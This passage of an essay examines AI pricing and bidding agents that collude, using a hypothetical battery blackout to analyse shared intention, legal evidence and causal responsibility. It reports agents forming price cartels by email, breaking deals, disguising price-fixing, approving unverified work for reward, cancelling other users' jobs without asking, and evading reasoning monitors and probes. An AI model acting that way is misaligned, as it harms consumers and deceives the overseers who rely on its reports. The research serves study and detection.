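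The main weakness of this experiment is that both firms used the same model in a very simple market. Fish and colleagues report that the results held with random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agent and the newer GPT-5.2. Keppo and colleagues examined differences between the sellers more closely, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, and found that some matter a great deal. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which the instructions told them to maximise profit.

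| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
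| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The gap between 22% and 7% supports the idea behind the RealPage settlement, that restricting access to competitors' data makes coordination harder. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help consumers, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. The figure for three sellers is surprising, since economists expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added. It may partly reflect the lower competitive price used as the baseline. The three agents also took longer to settle on prices.

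Battery operators decide how much to sell as well as at what price, so experiments on quantities are closer to the blackout. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms that all ran on GPT-4 chose how much to produce. Prices stayed above the competitive level, mainly because the leading firms cut their output. The researchers call this intentional. They calculated that if each firm had kept choosing the output that was best for itself, the firms would have reached the competitive outcome within six steps. This shows that the competitive outcome was easy to find, but not that the agents found it and rejected it. In an earlier experiment with several products, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents divided the market among themselves.

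### Agents that write to each other

The agents in the pricing experiments couldn't talk to each other. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, lets agents email each other in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Several models run their own vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to finish with the most money. The models often come from different developers, which makes these games especially relevant to the blackout.

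According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in a game reported in February 2026, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. An unofficial summary by Claude World lists the other members as an older Claude model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization".

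In July's test, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three wrote to each other under pseudonyms. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* ("Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless' running a vending machine"), gives the details. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent Sol an angry email but said it wouldn't report the scheme to the simulated management, which never intervened.

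These emails show agents agreeing on a minimum price, which one proposed and the others accepted. Between human shopkeepers, this would be ordinary price-fixing, even though one of the agents cheated. Whether a court could treat it as an agreement between the agents' operators is a separate question.

The games are weaker evidence of what agents in general will do. Andon Labs gave the agents an email channel, told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and scored them on it. It ran only a few games with each set of models, and some models wrote that they knew they were in a simulation. Results also varied sharply between models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every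 time. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, the other two models in the September games, didn't collude either.

Agents that have started colluding may continue after the reward for it is gone. Cahyono had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, with a reward that favoured approving the work anyway. The pairs began accepting unverified work, some of them after explicitly agreeing to do so, and continued after Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped. When he replaced one agent in a pair, the new agent at first refused to approve unverified work. But if the reward was still in place, the pair began colluding again, even when the new agent was a different model. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion, and so did repairing the checking process so that honest work was possible. The experiment suggests that a battery operator might not solve the problem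 by replacing one agent if the others still remember past evenings and still earn more by withholding. It doesn't show that collusion starts by itself, because its design rewarded dishonest approval.

### When agents fail to coordinate

Agents can also cause harm together by coordinating too little. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users had different goals and shared a scarce resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget, but a sensible compromise was available.

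The teams did worse than a single agent in all four settings. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team whose agents couldn't achieved 7%. As teams grew, many agents did nothing. Agents running on some other models, including OpenAI's, repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

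In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients needed appointments on a fully booked day, so an agent had to move a routine patient to make room. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases and a single agent in 93%. Opus 5 teams did better without a messaging channel, though they could still read shared patient notes. In 80% of the multi-call cases that Opus 5 teams failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information usually wasn't the problem. Adding three instructions, including one not to put off urgent patients with alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

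*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated a possible cause that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. The researchers asked AI agents to write software that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. Sometimes one agent wrote the software, and sometimes a manager agent divided the work among eight others.

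Software from the teams usually missed more sick patients than software from a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. With two older models, the difference was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's ability doesn't predict how its teams will behave.

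Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and less often tried to fix the harm they found. Averaged across models, the single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the team. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. However, the AI model that classified these behaviours from the agents' transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the classifications. The explanation was also weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help the teams, but appointing one agent as safety lead often did, especially when combined with a written safety specification.

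Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents that shared a model, a goal and an employer, so their teams resemble the staff of one company more than three rival battery operators. Still, their finding is close to Thompson's problem of many hands, with software agents in place of people. Nobody planned to let patients die, and the harm came from work that none of the agents did.

Shared information can also cause problems. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose one of two services or waited. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, groups that shared a number left more capacity unused, although the agents chose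 each service about equally often overall. Presumably the shared number made the agents' choices more alike. A shared price forecast could have the same effect on three battery agents, even if none of them reacted to what the others did.

### What people had asked for

The experiments differ in what the agents told each other and in what people had told the agents to do.

| Study | Harmful joint outcome | Agreement between agents | What people asked for |
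|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | High prices | None | Maximum profit |
| Assad and colleagues | Higher margins where all rivals adopted | Not observable | Unknown |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | High prices, in theory | None needed | Each seller's own revenue |
| Fish and colleagues | High prices | None | Long-run profit |
| Keppo and colleagues | High prices among similar agents | None | Profit over a set period |
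| Andon Labs | Cartels in some games | Yes, by email | The highest bank balance |
| Cahyono | Approval of unverified work | Explicit in some pairs | Checks on each other's work, with a reward for approving it |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Wasted budgets and missed patients | No agreement to cause harm | Each user's own request |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Missed sepsis cases | No agreement to cause harm | Safety and low cost, which were incompatible |

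The researchers in the laboratory experiments never told agents to fix prices or hurt anyone, but their instructions still affected how the agents behaved. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, a few harmless-looking words about profit made collusion worse, and Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to instructions to avoid collusion. An operator who writes "maximise long-run profit" has chosen a goal that can lead to high prices, but that is far from intending them. Researchers acted as the operators in these experiments, so learning what real operators intend would require studying them directly.

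On this evidence, the learned version of the blackout is plausible, particularly if the three agents are patient and see the same record of past bids. It is less likely if they use very different kinds of software, or if the town's other suppliers compete hard, since Keppo and colleagues found almost no effect with five sellers. Three agents that had learned nothing from each other might also withhold power on the same evening because each expected a better price at seven, a possibility that has no equivalent in the pricing experiments.

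## How to tell a shared plan from independent adaptation

People can make the same movements with or without a shared plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from the philosopher John Searle. Rain starts to fall on a park, and everyone runs to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. They are acting together only in the performance, and Searle thinks the difference lies in what they intend.

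A court that has only the market's record of bids is like someone watching the film. Before it can find that the battery operators had a common plan, it needs to know what makes an intention shared and what would count as evidence of one.

### What makes an intention shared

The most detailed answer comes from Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*. He describes two people travelling to Boston together and gives five conditions. Applied to three operators who want to withhold power, they are roughly these:

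1. Each operator intends that all three fleets withhold, rather than just its own.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the others' intentions to do the same. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking. Someone who gets a companion to Boston by shutting them in the boot of the car doesn't meet this condition.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans *mesh*, meaning that they can all carry them out together, and adjusts to the others with the joint aim in mind. If one operator means to wait until seven and another until nine, they will try to settle on a time.
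4. Each keeps its intention only as long as the others keep theirs, other things being equal.
5. All of this is common knowledge, in the sense that each operator has evidence of what the others intend.

The operators can have different motives, and much of this can stay unspoken. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so there may be other ways to share an intention.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks people share an intention when each has openly shown that they are ready to commit together with the others. Personal intentions alone are not enough. The result is a *joint commitment*, which none of them can cancel alone. Each owes the others their part, and the others may rebuke anyone who drops out. On her account, two walkers who agreed to climb a hill still have that plan even if each has privately decided to turn back halfway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy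 notes that her account may be too strong, because it doesn't let anyone withdraw on their own.

Christopher Kutz requires much less. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains his idea of a *participatory intention*, which is one person's intention to do their part in something collective. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who has this intention is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe some of them end up in land mines. Even if he dislikes this, Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. Kutz argues that people in such jobs can't sincerely see themselves as uninvolved. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves well enough to do so. She would ask instead whether a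 person's account of their job makes sense, given what the organisation does.

In *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, Salomone-Sehr denies that acting together requires a shared intention. Even if that is right, it doesn't help establish a common plan, because the law requires an agreement.

### Applying the accounts to operators and developers

Operators who agreed beforehand that their fleets would withhold share an intention on all three accounts. In the learned version, the agents appear to meet Bratman's third and fourth conditions, since each adjusts to the others and waits only while they wait. But no operator intends that all three fleets withhold. Bratman makes the same distinction with an example from Gilbert. People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together.

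Operators who notice the pattern and are glad of it are harder to classify. Each may now want all three fleets to keep waiting, expect this to happen because the others want it too, and know that the others can see the same results. That comes uncomfortably close to Bratman's list, but the operators probably lack any willingness to help one another. A traveller who intends a joint trip has reason to help a companion struggling with the luggage. If one operator's software crashed, its rivals would presumably take its sales. If they held back until it recovered, or paid it for the sales it had given up, they would look much more like partners.

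Gilbert's account suggests that complaints between rivals are another clue to a shared plan. An operator that complains to a rival for selling at six o'clock is acting as though the rival owed it something. Rivals who are merely adapting to each other have no grounds for that complaint.

Developers rarely meet Bratman's conditions, because a company that sells a bidding agent usually intends only to sell it. Kutz's account could cover more of them. In *Acting Together*, Kutz (2010) describes a bank robbery involving a driver and a gun dealer. The driver knows he is taking part in a robbery, but not that the target is a bank. The dealer carelessly failed to check the robber's police record. Only the driver intends to take part in a crime. Most developers are at worst like the dealer. A developer that learns what its customers are doing together, and keeps improving the agent for that purpose,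 is closer to the driver.

### Applying them to the agents

A Q-learning program has a table of scores and nothing that represents what its rival intends, so it can't meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention. The case is less clear for agents that run on language models. In the vending-machine cartel, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, the other models accepted, and Claude Opus 5 complained when Sol undercut them. Gilbert would look for this kind of offer, acceptance and rebuke. On Bratman's account, the models probably had no shared intention, because Sol broke the deal immediately and so seems never to have intended that they all keep to it.

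A court can mostly avoid the philosophical question of whether such a model intends anything, because the agents can't be parties to a common plan in law. The court has to decide whether the people and companies behind the agents had one.

### From coordinated agents to a plan among their operators

To get from "the agents coordinated" to "the operators had a plan", a court has to accept four claims:

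- The agents were responding to one another, and not just to the same weather or the same forecast.
- Their coordination amounted to an agreement or a plan.
- Each operator made that plan its own, by giving it to the agent, authorising it or adopting it later.
- Each operator knew or expected that the others had done the same.

In the learned version, the second claim is doubtful and the last two fail. The third can fail even if agents agree on a price in writing. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* starts from the principle that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. That is too broad as a general legal rule, since a company can authorise software to make commitments for it. The paper also warns that there may be no traceable connection between an AI agent's decision and any particular human. It gives ultimate responsibility for an agent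 to its owner. But an operator can be responsible for what its agent does without having intended it, and a common plan requires intention.

The fourth claim can be false even if the others are true. One operator might tell its agent to form a cartel while the other two know nothing about it. Or each operator might separately tell its agent to wait whenever its rivals wait. The operators would then have matching policies but no shared plan.

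*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) would skip these steps. In its experiments, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep prices high even when instructed not to collude. The paper concludes that the law should assume that a company using such an agent intends to collude, unless tests show that the agent's behaviour preserves competition. This evidence is a good reason to test agents before they trade, but a poor reason to assume that a company intended to collude when it instructed its agent not to.

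The paper considers the objection that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. It replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain or courts find it hard to prove. This reply omits Turner's main reason, that a court couldn't sensibly tell the sellers what to do instead.

### How much parallel withholding proves

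Suppose that operators have an agreement in 5% of markets like the town's. All the fleets withhold together in 90% of markets with an agreement and in 30% of those without one. An investigator then finds a second clue, such as an unexplained meeting between the operators, which turns up in 80% of markets with an agreement and in 10% of those without one. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 markets to show how the inference works.

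| Evidence so far | Markets with an agreement | Markets without | Probability of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Fleets withhold together | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Fleets withhold together, plus the second clue | 36 | 28.5 | 56% |

Parallel withholding nearly triples the probability of an agreement, but an agreement is still unlikely. The second clue raises the probability much more because it is eight times as common in markets with an agreement as in markets without one. Together, the two clues are just enough for a civil claim, where an agreement has to be more likely than not, but far too little for a criminal conviction.

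Now suppose that agents have become good at adapting to each other, so that fleets without an agreement withhold together 80% of the time.

| Evidence so far | Markets with an agreement | Markets without | Probability of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets withhold together | 45 | 760 | 6% |
| Fleets withhold together, plus the second clue | 36 | 76 | 32% |

Parallel withholding now barely raises the probability of an agreement, from 5% to about 6% even if every agreement led to withholding. Adding the same second clue, which was enough to win the civil case before, now leaves the claimant well short of winning. As agents get better at coordinating on their own, parallel conduct becomes weaker evidence of an agreement, and the claimant needs more evidence of other kinds. The starting 5% might fall too, because operators whose agents will withhold anyway have less reason to risk an illegal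 deal.

This fits the American rule, cited in *Operational Agency*, that evidence of a conspiracy must tend to exclude the possibility of independent action. Conduct common among independent agents can't meet that standard.

The calculation also assumes that the second clue is independent of the first. High profits on tight evenings wouldn't qualify, because withholding produces them whether or not anyone agreed to it. Forty evenings of parallel withholding aren't forty separate clues either, because an agent that has learned to withhold will probably do so every time.

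### Evidence about each party

Some evidence concerns only the agent, and a court needs something more to connect it to a person or company.

| Evidence | Whom it mainly concerns | What would suggest a shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator, or the developer if they came with the product | An order to wait for as long as particular rivals do |
| Messages between agents | The agents, and any operator that arranged or read them | An agreement that staff on each side saw and left in place |
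| Training objectives | The developer | A reward for the combined profit of all three fleets |
| Records of reasoning | The agent | Decisions that rely on a rival's promise |
| Overrides | The operator | Staff stop the agent from selling early, although selling would have earned more |
| Keeping the agent running | The operator, and a developer that still updates the agent | Each operator knows that the others have noticed the pattern and are carrying on |

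An incriminating instruction is strong evidence against the operator who wrote it, but a harmless one is weak evidence of anyone's innocence, because agents can coordinate even when their instructions mention only profit. An operator who knew that instructions against collusion often fail could also add one just to look innocent.

Messages can suggest a shared plan that doesn't exist or hide one that does. *Colosseum* (2026) argues that auditors have to analyse messages and actions together, because each can give a different picture on its own. Sol's emails, for instance, would have suggested a cartel even though Sol's prices were already breaking it.

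Besides setting an agent's training objective, developers and operators choose settings such as how much weight it gives to future profit. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test of those choices for two sellers that use Q-learning. An investigator compares their actual prices with the prices expected if each seller had chosen the best settings for itself, given the other's choice. If the prices don't match, for example because both sellers charge far more than the competitive price, they may have chosen settings that suited them jointly. The test is promising because it concerns a decision that people made. But a seller that kept the default settings might also fail it, and the investigator has to know what kind of program set the prices.

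*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine language models that set prices in a simulated market, and found no significant relationship between collusion and how accurately a model's record of its reasoning explained its prices. Such records seem an obvious place to look for an agent's plan. The paper measured whether the factors mentioned in them were the ones the prices followed, and whether cooperative or competitive talk matched the pricing. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost as much profit as a monopolist would. Its records openly described cooperation but were among the least accurate about what drove its prices. GPT-5's records were the most accurate, and it still earned well above the competitive level.

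Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. Their title makes the stronger claim that it "cannot detect collusion", but they accept that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination by reading what the models wrote. Other agents reveal much less in their writing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), at least one agent colluded in 229 rounds of an experiment, but only two of those rounds contained written reasoning about collusion. *Collusion Risks* found that researchers could steer an agent's reasoning towards collusion without another model detecting any difference in the text. A record that doesn't mention collusion is therefore weak evidence that an agent acted independently.

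Researchers have also tried to read a model's internal activity with small classifiers called probes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes five probes trained on agents that were instructed to collude. When tested on agents that had begun colluding by themselves, three did no better than chance. Probes may therefore work best on agents that were told to collude, where an investigator could have read the instructions instead.

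Overrides and decisions to keep an agent running are more useful evidence because people make them. An operator that stops its agent from selling early has shown what it wants. Leaving the agent running to keep the pattern going may be enough under Kutz's account, though it still isn't an agreement.

### Testing an agent without its partners

An investigator with copies of the agents can rerun them under different conditions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated a well-known Q-learning experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They then stopped the learning and paired each program with one from a different run. On a scale from 0 for competitive prices to 1 for monopoly prices, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the high prices had depended on which programs were paired together.

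They also re-examined the evidence that such programs punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price instead, its partner usually still responded with a price cut, which does not fit the punishment explanation. A program that had worked out its best reply to its partner could have earned 17.5% more on average. High prices seem to have lasted because the programs never tried the better alternatives, not because the threat of retaliation deterred price cuts. A price war after a price cut is therefore much weaker evidence of a learned threat than it first appeared.

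The stranger test alone can't identify a plan. These programs coordinated only with their own partners, even though nobody had planned anything. The language-model agents that Cahyono studied could resume colluding with a replacement partner, so an agent that keeps withholding among strangers isn't necessarily acting independently.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, ran tests much closer to the blackout. They trained four bidding agents in 18 versions of a small simulated power market and examined three that looked suspicious. First they forced one agent to bid competitively and checked whether the others punished it and later relented. Then they retrained the agents to be short-sighted and have little memory. Finally they let each agent in turn switch to whatever paid best against the others, to see whether an early gain would turn into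 a loss for everyone.

Two cases fitted tacit collusion on all three tests. The third fitted none of them, although its prices were also above the competitive level. Those prices were probably due to structural market power, because limits on the power lines left some generators with little competition. In the first two cases, short-sighted agents often bid about as high as before and only the punishment disappeared, so structural market power probably explains part of those high prices too.

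This is the kind of analysis the town's lawyers would want, but three simulated cases can't establish an error rate. The researchers also forced agents only towards competitive bids, and didn't check whether forcing them in the other direction would set off the same response, as it did when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried it.

An auditor may not have copies of every agent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) therefore defines non-collusion so that a seller can demonstrate it alone, whatever the other sellers do. The auditor looks for a consistent change that would have earned the seller more, such as selling at six every evening it had waited until seven. If no such change would have earned much more, the seller has low *calibrated regret* and passes.

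Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended the audit to sellers that never use certain prices, so that fewer competitive sellers would fail it. They also found that colluding sellers can pass if the auditor doesn't know their costs, because high prices can look like a sensible response to high costs. This is a particular problem with batteries, because the main cost of selling at six o'clock is giving up the chance to sell at seven. An operator could therefore defend almost any amount of waiting with an optimistic enough price forecast.

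An audit of one seller also can't show whether its bids move together with a rival's. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that each agent's record can look perfectly competitive even when coordination between the agents costs the other side of the market money. In their experiments, two agents running on the same model made slightly correlated bids, while agents on different models didn't.

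Comparing pairs of bidders also produces errors. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where honest bidders' bids often moved together. To flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a test would have to ignore any correlation below about 0.5, roughly ten times the correlation they had found between copies of one model. More data wouldn't solve this. One company lawfully bidding under several names can also produce the same pattern as a conspiracy, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market.

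Suppose somebody nevertheless built an audit that flagged 80% of the markets with an agreement and only 5% of the rest. If the probability of an agreement were 5% before the audit, a positive result would raise it to about 46%. A real audit would also detect coordination between agents whether or not their operators had agreed to it, so in the learned version it could correctly detect coordination among all three agents without providing evidence of a plan.

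An audit may be more useful before a blackout than after one. If an operator receives a report that its agent withholds only when its rivals do, a court can later find out who read it, when, and what they told the other operators.

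## Whether anyone's contribution was essential

To convict a battery operator as a co-perpetrator, a court would need proof of a shared plan and proof that the operator's contribution was essential, meaning that the crime would have failed or gone significantly differently without it. If only two fleets withhold, both contributions are essential, because either operator could have prevented the blackout by selling, which would have raised the supply from 90 megawatts to 130. If the third fleet withholds too, no operator could have prevented the blackout alone. The third company's participation therefore seems to give all three a defence.

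Prosecutors could rely on the words "significantly differently". If one fleet had sold, the town would have been 10 megawatts short instead of 50. That makes a big difference if the network company can cut off districts in turn, but none if any shortfall brings down the whole network. Suppose the whole network does fail.

### Replies to the defence

A court could judge each operator's role as it appeared before the event, as the prosecution wanted in Lubanga. Suppose an operator thinks each rival will withhold with probability p, independently of the other. Its own choice matters only if exactly one rival withholds, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 50%, withholding raises the chance of a blackout from 25% to 75%. If p is 95%, it raises the chance only from about 90% to nearly 100%. An operator could then improve its defence by being surer that its rivals would withhold too, which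 can't be right.

The reply works better if the court looks at the operators' promises instead of the megawatts they withheld. In the agreed version, each operator may have joined only on condition that both the others did. Any refusal would then have ended the plan, so each promise was essential even though no single fleet's withholding was. The judges in Duterte accepted that a person can make an essential contribution when the participants first conceive the plan. But if two of the operators would have gone ahead anyway, the third one's promise was not essential either. The argument also doesn't apply to the learned version, because nobody promised anything.

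Another reply is to treat the group's acts as one, since the three fleets together were plainly essential. The court then needs a reason to group them. One possible reason comes from *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018), which holds a coalition to blame for an outcome if it knew how to prevent it. Any two of the operators could have prevented the blackout by selling. They presumably knew this in the agreed version, but they may not have in the learned version, because none of them had seen that the outcome depended on all three fleets. Even where the group is clear, the International Criminal Court requires each accused to have played an essential role, so this reply would change the court's test rather than satisfy it.

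The simplest reply is to accept a substantial contribution as enough. Each fleet withheld 40 of the missing 120 megawatts, which is hard to call trivial. Judge Fulford's test and joint criminal enterprise would both allow this, and the English civil rule on material contribution gives a similar result. But the court would then lose its main way of separating those who commit a crime from those who help.

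### Tests for overdetermined harm

The NESS test, which the American tort scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s, supports the last reply. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that actually existed. One such set has four conditions: the town needs 100 megawatts, all suppliers together can provide 170, the first fleet withholds, and the second fleet withholds. Together these guarantee a blackout whatever the third fleet does. Without the first fleet's withholding, the other three conditions don't guarantee one, so that withholding is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two fleets. Puppe reasoned in much the same way about the unanimous board.

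The computer scientist Joseph Halpern complains that such definitions leave people to work out what counts as a sufficient condition, or as part of one. Suppose a small generator also held back 5 megawatts. Two whole fleets withholding are enough without it, and one fleet plus the generator isn't enough, so the generator doesn't seem to be a cause. But the first two fleets can also be described as having withheld *at least 66* megawatts. That condition leaves the town with up to 104 megawatts, and the generator's 5 would reduce the supply to 99. On this description, the generator is a necessary element.

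Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, use a formal model instead, with variables for what each party does and equations for what follows. Their definition, as Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, present it, has three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some change to other parts of the model, the outcome would have depended on the act. With the act in place, the outcome must still happen despite that change, even if any of the steps between them are fixed as they actually happened.
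3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

In the battery case, if one of the three rival fleets sells, the blackout depends on each of the other two. This is true whichever fleet sells, so all three are causes.

The second condition matters when one act causes the harm before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed, but only Suzy's throw is a cause, provided the model includes whose rock hit. Similarly, if two fleets withheld at six o'clock and the town went dark at once, a third operator whose agent would have started withholding at half past six didn't cause the blackout.

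Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each winning voter's degree is 1. When two fleets withhold, no change is needed, so each has a degree of 1. When all three withhold, one rival must sell first, so each has a degree of 1/2.

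The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides an outcome among those who produced it. If the three fleets withheld one after another, the town would go dark when the second one withheld, whatever the order. Each fleet is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a 1/3 share.

| Test | What it measures for a fleet that withheld | Two fleets withhold | All three withhold |
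|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Whether it could have prevented the blackout alone | Yes | No |
| NESS | Whether it was needed in some set of conditions that was enough | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl | Whether the blackout would depend on it after some change elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | How close it came to being decisive | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | How often it tips the town into darkness, over all orders | 1/2 | 1/3 |

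A degree of responsibility of 1 means the outcome depended on the act as things stood, which is close to what "essential" means in the Lubanga case. A court could accept a lower degree, but if any degree above zero were enough, every cause would count as essential.

### Why the numbers aren't shares of the damages

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to one. If each operator paid its degree times the £9 million loss, the town would collect £13.5 million when three fleets withheld and £18 million when two did. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which both matter to whether someone deserves blame. They define a separate *degree of blame*, which is roughly the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, given what it believed or ought to have believed. If ten marksmen fire and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows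 which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Shapley values do add up, so they look more like damages. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) report in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that Ferey and Dehez applied them to cases where the damage from each wrongdoer's act depends on earlier acts, and found that the results fit some existing case law. But the values can jump for reasons unrelated to fault. Suppose the fleets had 45, 40 and 35 megawatts instead of 40 each. Any two withholding would still cause a blackout, so each operator would owe £3 million. With 50, 40 and 30, the two smaller fleets couldn't cause a blackout without the largest, which would then owe £6 million while the others owed £1.5 million each. Shifting five megawatts from the smallest fleet to the largest would double the largest fleet's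 bill, even though no operator had been more careless.

Friedenberg and Halpern bring in what the parties could have done together. Their example is a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish die out if at least 10 overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to do so, so each can say that restraint would have been useless. Measured one at a time, they are hardly to blame, though as a group they clearly are. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure how much the group could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, then discount this for the cost:

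group blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

Here N sets how much cost reduces blame. Suppose the operators' best option was a joint reserve rule that cut the chance of a blackout from 90% to 10% and cost £1 million. If N is £4 million, the group's blame is 0.8 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.6. The fishermen would bear little blame if they couldn't coordinate because they shared no language. Competing battery operators share a language, but the legal risk of discussing when to sell raises their cost of coordinating.

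Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame. It is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the group's total, the parties' names don't affect their shares, and a party that adds more to the blame of every possible group never gets a smaller share. The philosopher David Cooper would probably have rejected the first requirement. He compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that nobody can say how much each one added.

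The result also depends on who is in the group. Suppose any two operators could have prevented the blackout by selling, but the market platform could have prevented it alone by imposing a reserve rule. Adding the platform to the calculation gives it a share of 1/2 and each operator only 1/6. Even an operator that sold might have a small share. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a committee that fails to pass a bill everyone wanted, a member who voted for it still has some blame because she could have pressured the others.

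The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examine whether a group can make a decision for which no member is individually responsible, which they call a *responsibility void*. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, in roughly Wright's sense, and had an alternative that made them less likely to be a cause. Overdetermination alone doesn't create a void here, because an operator that had sold at six o'clock wouldn't have been a cause, even though the town would still have gone dark. There could be a void if, for example, no operator had a realistic way to make its agent sell.

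These measures can help a court see why "it would have happened anyway" is a weak excuse for an operator. To set damages, the court also has to consider fault, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and who can pay.

### Splitting one fleet between its developer and operator

Each fleet's withholding involves at least two companies, a developer and an operator. To set aside overdetermination among the fleets, suppose only two withheld, so that each fleet was essential. Whether a fleet's developer and operator were each essential depends on what the court imagines them doing instead. The table lists four possibilities, with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in brackets.

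| Situation | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
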